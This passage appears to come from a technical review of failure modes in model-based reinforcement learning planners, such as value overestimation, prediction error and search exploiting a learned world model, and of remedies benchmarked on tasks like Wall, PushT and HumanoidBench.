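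In another test, cautious training targets alone were not enough. Training still used the lowest estimate, but the planner used the average of the ten, and the score on Gym's Humanoid task fell from 10,526 to 2,730. The average Gym score fell by 0.33 according to the paper's summary, but by 0.72 according to its results for each task.

None of these tests ran ten value functions without search, so MRS.Q's small gain over MR.Q on Gym may not come from planning. Taking the minimum of ten value functions also helped TD-MPC2 less. It raised TD-MPC2's score from 0.22 to about 0.33 on the humanoid with hands, and from 0.41 to 0.48 on Gym, where the gain is within the margin of error. Either a lot of inflation remained, or something else also limited TD-MPC2's score.

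### Training the policy to follow the planner

Three methods from 2025 try to remove the mismatch by bringing the policy closer to the planner. Lin and colleagues' method, TD-M(PC)², adds a term to the policy's training that penalizes actions the planner was unlikely to choose. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and doesn't alter the planner. On HumanoidBench with hands, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score after two million steps, and its value estimates were much closer to the real returns. A version whose policy was trained only to imitate the planner, not to maximize value, did nearly as well on the two tasks they tested.

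In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC), Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train the policy entirely by imitating the planner, and the value function learns the value of that policy. The planner's stored choices go out of date as the system improves, so BMPC reruns the search on 20 stored samples after every ten updates.

Their experiments also help separate evaluator error from search failure. On two difficult running tasks, they let the imitating policy propose plans to the planner while the value function kept learning from the old policy, and performance did not improve. It improved only when the value function learned from the imitating policy too, which suggests that poor values, not a lack of good plans, had been the obstacle in these tasks.

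BMPC computes its value targets from only one step of prediction in the world model, because targets that used more steps worked less well. Wang and colleagues think this happened because prediction errors accumulated too quickly.

The third method, BOOM, comes from *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its policy also imitates the planner, but gives more weight to actions that the value function rates highly. This helps the policy avoid copying some of the planner's poor choices, though errors in the value function can distort the weights.

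Chang and colleagues ran all three methods for a million steps:

| System | Gym | DMC | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q's large lead on Gym is weak evidence for the remedies, since MR.Q already scored 1.46 there without search. The lead on HumanoidBench with hands is better evidence, because MR.Q had no such advantage over TD-M(PC)² and BMPC there.

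Chang and colleagues argue that the planner is a poor target for imitation because its choices keep changing. They compared chosen actions every 1,000 training steps and found that the planner's had changed much more than the policy's. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem with BMPC, which never carries out the plans from its repeated searches. If one of those plans exploits an error, real experience may never correct it.

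Matching the policy more closely to the planner also leaves other value errors in place. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) kept the world model design and search procedure of TD-M(PC)² but changed the value targets, lowered a plan's final value where the value functions disagreed, and made the policy imitate successful episodes more strongly. The average score rose from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on hurdles, but fell from 852 to 658 on running. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 255 on the balancing task.

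### What three-step plans leave untested

Chang and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation matters more than making the world model more accurate. They showed that reducing overestimation helps, but they did not test a more accurate world model. They used the simulator only to measure errors, not to plan. A direct test would run each candidate plan from the trained MR.Q with search in the simulator for three steps, then apply the same value function to the real end state. If MR.Q still chose badly, prediction error could not be the explanation.

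Their error measurements can't replace this test, because they come from situations the trained agents reached. The planner compares hundreds of plans before each action and may pick one because of an unusual error, as happened with the ball in the cup. The success of MRS.Q doesn't settle the question either, because caution about values may also suppress model exploitation. If the world model predicts a strange state, the ten value functions' estimates for it will probably differ, and the lowest will count against the plan. Sims and colleagues found the reverse, that caution about the world model had been suppressing value errors.

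The short horizon matters too. A three-step rollout gives prediction errors little time to build up, and it leaves most of the score to the value function. A bound that Lin and colleagues take from earlier work covers all three sources of failure. If the program knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to

$$
\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\gamma h^2\,\delta \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_p}{1-\gamma^H} \;+\; \frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\varepsilon_V .
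$$

As before, $h$ is the effective horizon of the task and $\delta$ is the transition error. $\varepsilon_p$ is how far the search falls short of the best-scoring plan, and $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest difference between the value function and the best achievable values. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a value error of one point can lead to a loss of up to 65 points with three-step plans, but only 9 with 20-step plans. Inflated values are therefore more dangerous in the systems that Chang and colleagues tested than they would be with longer plans.

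The weight of the transition error doesn't depend on the planning horizon, because in the worst case a single wrong step can lead to a state with a completely different value. Short plans limit the build-up of ordinary prediction errors, but they offer no guarantee against a single large error.

Longer plans are also harder to find. In Chang and colleagues' chain, where any wrong action leads to a dead end, random sampling almost never finds the right ten-step plan, even with an exact model and exact values. A program that looked one step ahead and followed the exact values would always succeed. The next state in the chain has a positive value because the reward is still reachable, and the dead end has a value of zero.

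Drawing some plans from a policy helps less as the plans get longer. If the policy picks the right action half the time, 24 samples from it will include the right three-step plan 96% of the time, but the right ten-step plan only 2% of the time. This is a good reason to keep plans short, but it doesn't explain why three-step search made MR.Q so much worse than its own policy.

### World models trained to predict value

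MuZero's world model turns the current state into a list of numbers and updates the list after each action. It doesn't learn to predict the next state or image, because training requires only that other parts of the network can compute the right rewards, values and moves from the list. This design is based on value equivalence, the idea that a model is good enough for a set of policies if it gives each of them the correct value, whatever states it predicts.

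He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero achieves this. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions actually earned, leaving out the value function.

The errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, even when MuZero chose the actions. He and colleagues also checked every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and every sequence of four in the others. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate scores to the policies that the same agent learned later. A planner needs accurate scores for such unfamiliar policies to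 find a better one.

He and colleagues compared search using the learned model with search using the true dynamics. To isolate the effect of the world model, they replaced the value network with random rollouts in either the learned model or the real environment. Without guidance from the policy, search with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and Breakout, and did much worse than search with the true dynamics in the pole task. With guidance, search with the learned model improved on the policy in the pole and landing tasks, but by much less than search with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy.

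Prediction error was clearly a cause of failure here, but the test was difficult for the world model because planning in the landing task reached up to 128 steps ahead, while MuZero had trained on ten-step rollouts. Chang and colleagues planned only three steps ahead and relied on the value function beyond that. Each study found the larger problem in the component that its planner relied on most.

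Guidance from the policy saved time. In the pole task, it also kept the search closer to familiar actions, and the model's errors on the plans the search examined were smaller. A policy that proposes plans can therefore reduce model exploitation as well as search failure.

Value equivalence also makes prediction error and evaluator error harder to separate. MuZero's predicted state has no meaning apart from the rewards, values and moves that the rest of the network computes from it. TD-MPC2 trains its model to match the next compressed state, but Evers and colleagues point out that its reward and value networks are still tied to the model, because they train on predicted states with targets based on what really happened. If the dynamics model makes a consistent mistake, these networks learn to compensate for it, much like the reward model that worked best in Talvitie's Shooter game. Giving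 such a system the true dynamics could therefore make its scores worse.

MR.Q trains its value function on encodings of real states, so adding a planner means using that function to score predicted states, which it has never trained on. This could be another reason why the same planner helped TD-MPC2 on DMC and hurt MR.Q. MR.Q's low unroll errors are evidence against this explanation, because they include the value function's response to predicted states. But they don't cover the many plans that the planner scored and never carried out.

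## Predicted and actual results as the search continues

Scoring a plan's predicted and real outcomes with the same evaluator isolates prediction error. Chang and colleagues did not do this for MR.Q's plans, but other researchers have, mostly for planners with a simple evaluator, such as a known reward or the distance to a goal image. Repeating the comparison during a search also shows whether more search improves the real outcome or only the predicted one.

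### Monsters that never fire

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a program to play a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game. They trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play to predict the next image in compressed form and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

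In early runs, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing. If a fireball started to form anyway, the policy could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy had access to the model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

To make them harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the model's predictions more random. These are the average scores:

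| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the policies from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the policy did. The model was therefore wrong about every policy, and the gap doesn't depend on the search selecting one that the model happened to overrate. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the policy scored higher in the real game than in the model. The best temperature is hard to know in advance because finding it requires testing policies in the real game.

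### Optimizing a plan until it fails

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, studied single searches instead of finished policies. In one example, the planner had to raise production in a simulated chemical reactor with three valves from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour without exceeding a pressure safety limit. The world model had learned from about half a million steps of normal operation. After 10,000 rounds of gradient-based optimization, the plan opened and closed the valves abruptly. When they ran it, the reactor behaved very differently from the forecast and exceeded the pressure limit.

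Boney and colleagues saw the same effect on HalfCheetah, where the planner controls six joints and knows the reward function. As the search continued, the predicted reward stayed high while the true reward fell. Gradient-based search exploited the model much more than CEM did. On a simpler task, swinging up a pole on a cart with a single control, the predicted and true rewards agreed. They conclude that the problem is worst when there are many controls, although it also occurred in the reactor, which has only three.

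Their remedy penalizes unfamiliar plans. They add noise to short stretches of recorded states and actions, and train a network $g$, called a denoising autoencoder, to restore the originals. If $G$ is the predicted return and $x_t$ is a short stretch of the plan, the planner then maximizes

$$
G \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \lVert g(x_t) - x_t \rVert^2 ,
$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal denoiser moves its input towards more common data, so it changes a familiar stretch only a little and a strange one a lot.

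On HalfCheetah, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, although the world model was already an ensemble. Gradient-based search failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. The standard deviations were large, at around 3,000. The penalty also discourages exploration. When a program with the penalty learned from scratch, its performance stopped improving after about ten episodes, below the level the older method eventually reached.

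### Good plans found and then lost

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Its main example is DINO-WM, a latent world model that predicts the features a pretrained network would extract from future camera images. In the Wall task, DINO-WM is used to plan a route through a door between two rooms.

The planner, CEM, evaluated 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. Each plan had 25 actions, which the model handled in five blocks of five. CEM scored a plan by the distance between its predicted final state and the goal. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator from the starting point and computed the distance to the goal in the same way for the image it actually produced.

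Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search and then fell to 0.39 after 30. With 60 rounds it was 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the 30 rounds, but the real cost rose after round 11. Searching past that round made the plans worse, whereas more search always produced a better plan in the earlier worked example with independent errors.

The decline was smaller with LeWorldModel (LeWM). Its success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door.

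Tian and colleagues compare these plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has optimized to fool a network. An optimized pattern of coloured blocks, for example, can make an image classifier report a cat with 99% confidence. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. To measure how often a search ends this way, they define

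$$
\text{adversarial rate} \;=\; \frac{\text{problems solved after some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved after some round}} .
$$

For CEM on Wall, 122 problems were solved by the plan from at least one round, but the final plan failed on 64 of them (52%). Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, this failure rate ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

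Luck inflates this measure, because a problem counts as solved if any of the planner's 30 plans happens to solve it. On Wall, the planner solved 82% of problems at some point, but no more than 56% in any single round. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between runs of their gradient planner in a maze. Each run solved 72% of the tasks on average, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one of three runs. The adversarial rate can also include evaluator errors, because it counts every lost problem, whatever the cause. The rise in real cost on Wall is better evidence of prediction error, because the evaluator stays the same throughout.

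Tian and colleagues also ran 50 candidates from a single round to see how much of the difference between their predicted costs was real. In round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost also appeared in the true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the search was selecting mostly for prediction error. Some of this drop may be hard to avoid, because the candidates become more alike as CEM narrows its sampling, so their true costs differ less.

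### Failures that look like successes

A planner could reject adversarial plans if it could recognize them. Tian and colleagues tested whether several warning signs could distinguish failed plans from successful ones among those CEM produced after it had already solved a problem. They report the probability that a failed plan scores as more suspicious on a given sign than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

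| Warning sign | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty measures | 0.56 | 0.63 |

For the failed plans, the models predict realistic end states in which the plan succeeds, but the planned actions won't produce those states. On Wall, all but one of the predicted end states were as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Cube 95% were. Talvitie's model of Shooter, by contrast, predicted garbled explosions that never occur in the game.

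Checking the actions helped a little on Wall, where some plans used larger actions than any in the training data. The share of such actions scored 0.63 as a warning sign. Limiting every action to the range in the data cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% on Wall but left it at 16% on Cube. Nearly all the actions on Cube were already within range, so the model's errors there came from how the actions were combined.

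### The mislabelled positions on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both, so its predicted changes in position were half as large as they should have been. As a result, the search chose actions that were too large.

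Retraining the model briefly on corrected positions raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. On a set of 50 problems, success was 0.84 after retraining with corrected labels and 0.42 after the same retraining with the original labels, so the extra training alone did not cause the improvement.

Correcting one prediction error, with the search and cost function unchanged, reduced the failure rate from 61% to 18%, removing about 70% of the failures. This is unusually direct evidence about the source of those failures. The remaining failures could still come from prediction, evaluation or search. The error is specific to this dataset, so the 70% reduction may not hold for other tasks.

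The faulty model had a normal error on its validation data, so a routine accuracy check did not expose the problem. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that, in general, a model's average error on recorded data does not limit the gap between the predicted and true costs of the plans that a search considers.

### Errors that persist from round to round

Liu and colleagues give a simple explanation of how gradient-based search exploits a model. Let $C$ be the true cost of a plan, $\hat C$ its predicted cost and $\varepsilon = C - \hat C$ the model's optimism about it. The planner changes the actions $a$ in the direction that lowers $\hat C$ fastest, which is

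$$
-\nabla_a \hat C \;=\; -\nabla_a C \;+\; \nabla_a \varepsilon .
$$

A search can raise a plan's predicted score by improving the plan's actual result or by increasing the model's overestimate of that result. When little real improvement is left to find, most further gains in the predicted score can come from overestimation.

Their measurements fit this account. At 720 points in the maze, they ran the plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps of search. The real distance from the subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then hardly changed. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The gap between the predicted and real distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the extra search didn't help, but it did much less harm than on Wall.

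CEM doesn't use gradients, but it can drift towards the same errors. In *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, Song and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters if an error stays the same from one iteration to the next. They made world models less precise by rounding their internal numbers coarsely, which can also reduce the computation needed to run them. Rounding to the nearest value gives a plan the same error every time, while rounding up or down at random gives errors that can change each time the model runs.

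They tried both kinds of rounding in TD-MPC2 on simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the average drop in success over the 19 settings in which ordinary rounding did harm:

| How the world model rounds | Drop in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| To the nearest value | 44.6 |
| At random, fixed for a whole episode | 50.1 |
| At random, fixed for one planning step | 34.9 |
| At random, new each time and different for each candidate | 29.2 |
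| At random, new each time but the same for all candidates | 4.0 |

The random versions all had errors of the same typical size, so the large differences between them come from how long each error lasted and whether the candidates shared it. Fresh errors helped only when the search had several rounds, and with one round they did no better than rounding to the nearest value.

Song and Lee also rounded the reward network in TD-MPC2, so those results mix prediction error with evaluator error. In DINO-WM, they rounded only the prediction network. Fresh shared errors removed at least half of the damage there in four of five settings. On a different set of TD-MPC2 tasks, from the DeepMind Control Suite, fresh shared errors removed that much in only 5 of 12.

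An ordinary learned model behaves like the fixed versions, because its weights don't change during a search. An error that makes a bad plan look good in one round will do so again in the next. Raising the temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's model may have helped because the randomness kept the policy from relying on one exact prediction.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted outcome. It builds on *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which trains a second network to infer which action leads from one state to the next. If the action the network infers from two predicted states differs from the planned one, the planner penalizes the plan.

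The world models that Tian and colleagues studied predict one state for every five actions, so the individual actions cannot be recovered from the states. For example, going right and then up leads to the same place as going up and then right. The sum of the actions can still be recovered from the states before and after them, so the check compares only sums. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost perfectly, but its predictions of single actions were no better than always guessing the average action.

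For a plan with $H$ blocks of actions, let $s(a_t)$ be the sum of the actions in block $t$, and $g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1})$ the sum that the network infers from the predicted states before and after it. The mismatch is

$$
r(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \bigl\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \bigr\rVert^2 ,
$$

and the planner minimizes

$$
\hat C(a) \;+\; \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat C)}{\sigma(r)}\; r(a) .
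$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. Dividing by $\sigma(r)$ and multiplying by $\sigma(\hat C)$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the check. The check can work without identifying every bad plan, as long as a plan with a falsely low predicted cost has a mismatch enough larger than a better plan's to outweigh that low cost.

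The network trains in minutes, and the check adds 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time. It leaves the world model unchanged, unlike remedies that retrain the model on perturbed data, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* does. Here are the success rates without replanning:

| Task and world model | Planner | Success alone | Success with the check | Adversarial rate |
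|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Wall, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Reacher, LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube, LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| PushT, LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
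| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| PushT, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, and the gain was statistically significant in five. In the other six, it brought no significant gain and success usually fell. If a planner rarely exploits its model, the check has few bad plans to remove but can still steer the search away from good ones. The gain also varied by task and was small on Reacher, where the planner controls a jointed arm and the effects of successive actions don't simply add up.

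On Wall with DINO-WM, the check did almost as well as correcting the labels. It cut CEM's adversarial rate to 10%, and in round 20 about 80% of the predicted cost difference between candidates was still real, compared with 44% without it. Comparing single actions, as Seo and colleagues do, raised success only to 0.64. Stopping CEM at its best round gave 0.56, and tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45.

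Tian and colleagues also tried an ensemble on Wall, training four more prediction networks and penalizing plans on which the five disagreed. This reached 0.61, well above plain CEM but below the check. If the new networks learned from the same mislabelled positions, they would share much of the original's error, and the penalty would miss that shared error.

### How replanning hides the failures

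Benchmarks usually let the planner replan. The standard procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. CEM solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% after a second. With the round-trip check, the figures were 66% and 89%, so the final scores were almost the same. Replanning hid less of the difference on Cube, where the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

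Replanning may also keep the gap between predicted and actual results small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between the two when swinging up a two-part pendulum, and suggests that the likely reasons are a short horizon and replanning at every step.

Boney and colleagues found the opposite on HalfCheetah. Their planner started each search from the previous plan, so replanning continued the same optimization and gave it more chances to exploit the model. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) reports that CEM's average success fell from 61.5% to 40.5% when it replanned after every block of actions instead of every five.

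Reusing the old plan does not fully explain that drop, because CEM did even worse without reuse, at 34.0%. But a version that started from actions suggested by a learned network improved from 54.5% to 69.5% without reuse. An old plan may therefore help a planner that has no other starting point, but hinder one that has a better option.

Replanning can also expose a fault in the scoring. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that many planners score the state at the end of the horizon but carry out only the first part of the plan before replanning, so they never directly reach the moment they scored. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead fixed the problem on PushT and TwoRoom. A planner with perfect predictions could have the same problem, for example if every new plan reached the goal only at its last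 step.

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that planners that act on new observations often need much less search than they get. On Cube, LeWM solved 74% of tasks with 13% of its usual search and 71% with all of it. On Reacher, it needed 80% of its usual search to match its performance with the full search. INTACT, a system that starts from actions suggested by a learned network, solved every Reacher task with a thirtieth of its usual search, but only 85% with all of it. The paper compared success rates but did not compare predicted costs with real ones, so these results don't show whether prediction error made longer searches less successful.

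### Why a planner can be sound on one task and not another

CEM with DINO-WM had an adversarial rate of 52% on Wall and 0% on PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into position. DINO-WM uses a separately trained model for each task, so the two models may have different errors. A search also has to reach plans that the model overrates before it can exploit the model, and larger actions were enough to do this on Wall.

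Jia and colleagues had found that most failures on PushT were search failures. They improved CEM in several ways, including having it return the best plan from any round. The number of solved tasks rose from 62 to 71 out of 96 with DINO-WM, and from 68 to 78 with JEPA-WM. Lower predicted costs led to better results on PushT, whereas on Wall they eventually led to worse ones.

A model can have a low adversarial rate and still predict poorly, because the rate leaves out problems that the planner never solves, and a weak search may not reach the model's worst errors. Better average accuracy also does not guarantee a lower rate. When Tian and colleagues updated some internal statistics of the LeWM model for TwoRoom, its error on validation data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but its adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

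Longer search can make an individual attempt fail, even on a task where it usually does no harm. Chen (2026) tested this in *When More Planning Hurts*, using PushT with two related world models and eight starting scenes. After identical opening moves, the planner updated its next plan 4, 8 or 12 times, and all later searches were the same length. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 cases respectively.

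In one scene, the longest search with one of the models lowered the predicted cost from 21.7 to 7.5 but turned a success into a failure. Chen could not tell whether the predictions, the cost function or later decisions were responsible. Separating these causes requires tests that also vary the evaluator, such as those in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, which compare encoded distances with physical ones.

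## Testing the same candidate plans with predicted and real outcomes

An accurate world model can still lead to bad plans, a problem Lambert and colleagues named objective mismatch in 2020. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *IMWM*, where they added a small network to LeWM to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. The predictions then fitted held-out recordings much better, but when the planner used the uncertainty estimates to score plans, success fell in 14 of 27 comparisons and rose in 6.

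*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* reports that prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand when LeWM was trained without the term that keeps its encodings of different images spread out. The encodings collapsed, which made the next one very easy to predict, but planning success fell on all four tasks.

Neither result shows whether the prediction, the evaluator or the search caused the bad choices. Scoring the same candidate plans on both their predicted and real outcomes can help separate these causes.

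### Ranking 300 plans three ways

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* describes such a test on the same four tasks, PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube. The researchers repeated these steps from 64 starting points per task:

1. Restore the simulator to one exact state, including velocities and contacts that a camera image does not show.
2. Take the 300 plans, each 25 steps long, from the last round of LeWM's search.
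3. Predict where each plan ends, and compute the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the encoded goal image. This is the planner's usual score.
4. Run each plan in the simulator, encode the final image, and compute the same distance from that.
5. Measure how far the real result is from the goal physically, for example by the position and angle of the block.

Any difference between the rankings from steps 3 and 4 comes from prediction error. Any difference between the step 4 ranking and the ranking by physical result comes from evaluator error, either in the encoder or in the distance measure. The next table gives the rank correlation of each score with the physical result, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

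| Task | LeWM's predicted outcomes | Encoded real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the evaluator is almost perfect, and prediction error causes nearly all the ranking errors. On PushT, accurate predictions would improve the ranking a lot, but the evaluator would still misrank many plans. On Cube, the ranking would be close to random even with perfect predictions.

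CEM averages its 30 best-scoring plans to get the final one, so the result depends on which plans make the top 30. On each task, only about 3 to 4 plans were in the top 30 under both predicted and real outcomes, compared with an average of 3 for two random selections of 30 from 300.

The researchers scored the same plans with four other latent world models: DINO-WM, DreamerV3, PLDM, and PreJEPA. Using real outcomes instead of predicted ones clearly improved both the ranking and the physical quality of the top 30 plans in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, including all four on PushT but none on Cube.

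A planner can rank candidate plans poorly in this test and still usually succeed. In the same study, LeWM succeeded on 89% of PushT attempts and 86% of TwoRoom attempts, despite rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.06. By the last round, the search has narrowed to similar plans, and most of them may work on an easy attempt. Replanning also helps the planner succeed.

The plans are also hard to rank correctly, because LeWM's search kept them for their low predicted costs. Much of the remaining difference between their scores may be error, as Tian and colleagues found late in their searches. But the other four models had not selected these plans, and most of their predicted rankings were poor too, so the poor rankings can't be explained entirely by a model selecting for its own errors.

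Training reduced prediction error much faster than it improved the ranking of plans. Between the first and tenth pass through the PushT data, LeWM's error on these plans fell by 82%, while the rank correlation of its predicted scores rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 68%, but the ranking did not clearly improve.

### Errors that all candidates share

Part of the prediction error is the same for every candidate. A model might, for example, predict every plan's final state too far to the left. The rest differs from plan to plan, so it changes how the outcomes compare. Let $p_j$ be the predicted final state of plan $j$ and $z_j$ the encoded real one, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ over the $K$ candidates. The average squared error then splits exactly into these two parts:

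$$
\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2}_{\text{shared}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \bigl\lVert (p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\bigr\rVert^2}_{\text{action-specific}} .
$$

Unlike an equal error in every score, an equal shift in every predicted *state* can change the ranking, because the score depends on the distance to the goal. Removing the shared error changes the difference in cost between plans $i$ and $j$ by

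$$
2\,\langle \bar p-\bar z,\; p_i-p_j\rangle ,
$$

so only the part of the shift that points in the direction in which the plans differ has any effect. Suppose the goal is at zero on a line and two plans really end at 1 and 3. If the model shifts both predictions by 10 at right angles to the line, the first plan still has the lower cost. If it shifts both by 3 along the line, to −2 and 0, the second plan wins. The smaller error does the harm.

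Because the researchers had the real outcomes, they could correct one part of the error and leave the other. The clearest example is DINO-WM on Reacher:

| Predictions used for the score | Squared error left | Rank correlation | Physical error of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0.633 | 1.27 |
| Shared part corrected | 8% | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| Action-specific part corrected | 92% | 0.836 | 0.91 |
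| Both parts corrected | 0% | 0.700 | 1.41 |

Removing the shared error, which was 92% of the total, did not improve the ranking, but removing the other 8% improved it a lot. Perfect predictions also led to a worse ranking than predictions with only the shared error left in. The evaluator must therefore be imperfect, and the shared error happened to offset some of its mistakes.

The researchers repeated the comparison with the four additional models, using 256 new starting points per task. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those, correcting the action-specific part improved both the ranking and the top 30 more than correcting the shared part did. Correcting the shared part was not clearly better in any combination.

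However, correcting the shared part worked better than correcting the action-specific part on PushT and Reacher in a separate test with LeWM. In that test, the researchers averaged the top 30 plans and ran the result, as the real planner does. Correcting the action-specific part also uses more information, because it needs a separate correction for each of the 300 plans. The sizes of the two parts depend on the candidates. With four quite different plans per start instead of 300 similar ones, the action-specific part was larger in 15 of 16 combinations.

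A working planner cannot use corrections that depend on the real outcome. Training LeWM to reduce the action-specific error lowered it by 8% at best, on Reacher, and the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

### Distant goals in TwoRoom

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) changed only the evaluator in a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away.

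The planner looks 25 steps ahead. When the goal is nearby, the evaluator mainly has to detect whether a plan reaches it, but when the goal is distant, it has to measure whether the plan makes progress, as a value function does. The squared distance between encodings is a poor measure of progress toward distant goals. It rises with true distance up to about 80 units, then stays almost flat, and falls slightly beyond 120, so moving away from a distant goal can improve a plan's score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

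The encodings still contained the agent's position. A linear formula could recover it with an average error of 1.7 units, in an arena where some pairs of positions are over 150 units apart. Singh tried two replacement cost functions without retraining the world model. The first was the distance between the positions recovered by the linear formula. The second was a small network, trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, that estimated how many steps apart two images were.

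| Cost | 25 steps away | 100 steps away | 100 steps away, original LeWM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between encodings | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 98% | 34% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so chance could explain the differences for nearby goals, but the effect for distant goals is far too large for that.

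The learned cost measured straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, yet it led to better plans with the reproduced model. This appears to be because the learned cost reflects the wall between the rooms. For pairs of points equally far apart, it was 24% higher when the wall lay between them. The distance between decoded positions ignores the wall, and the distance between encodings was 4% lower for pairs on opposite sides of it.

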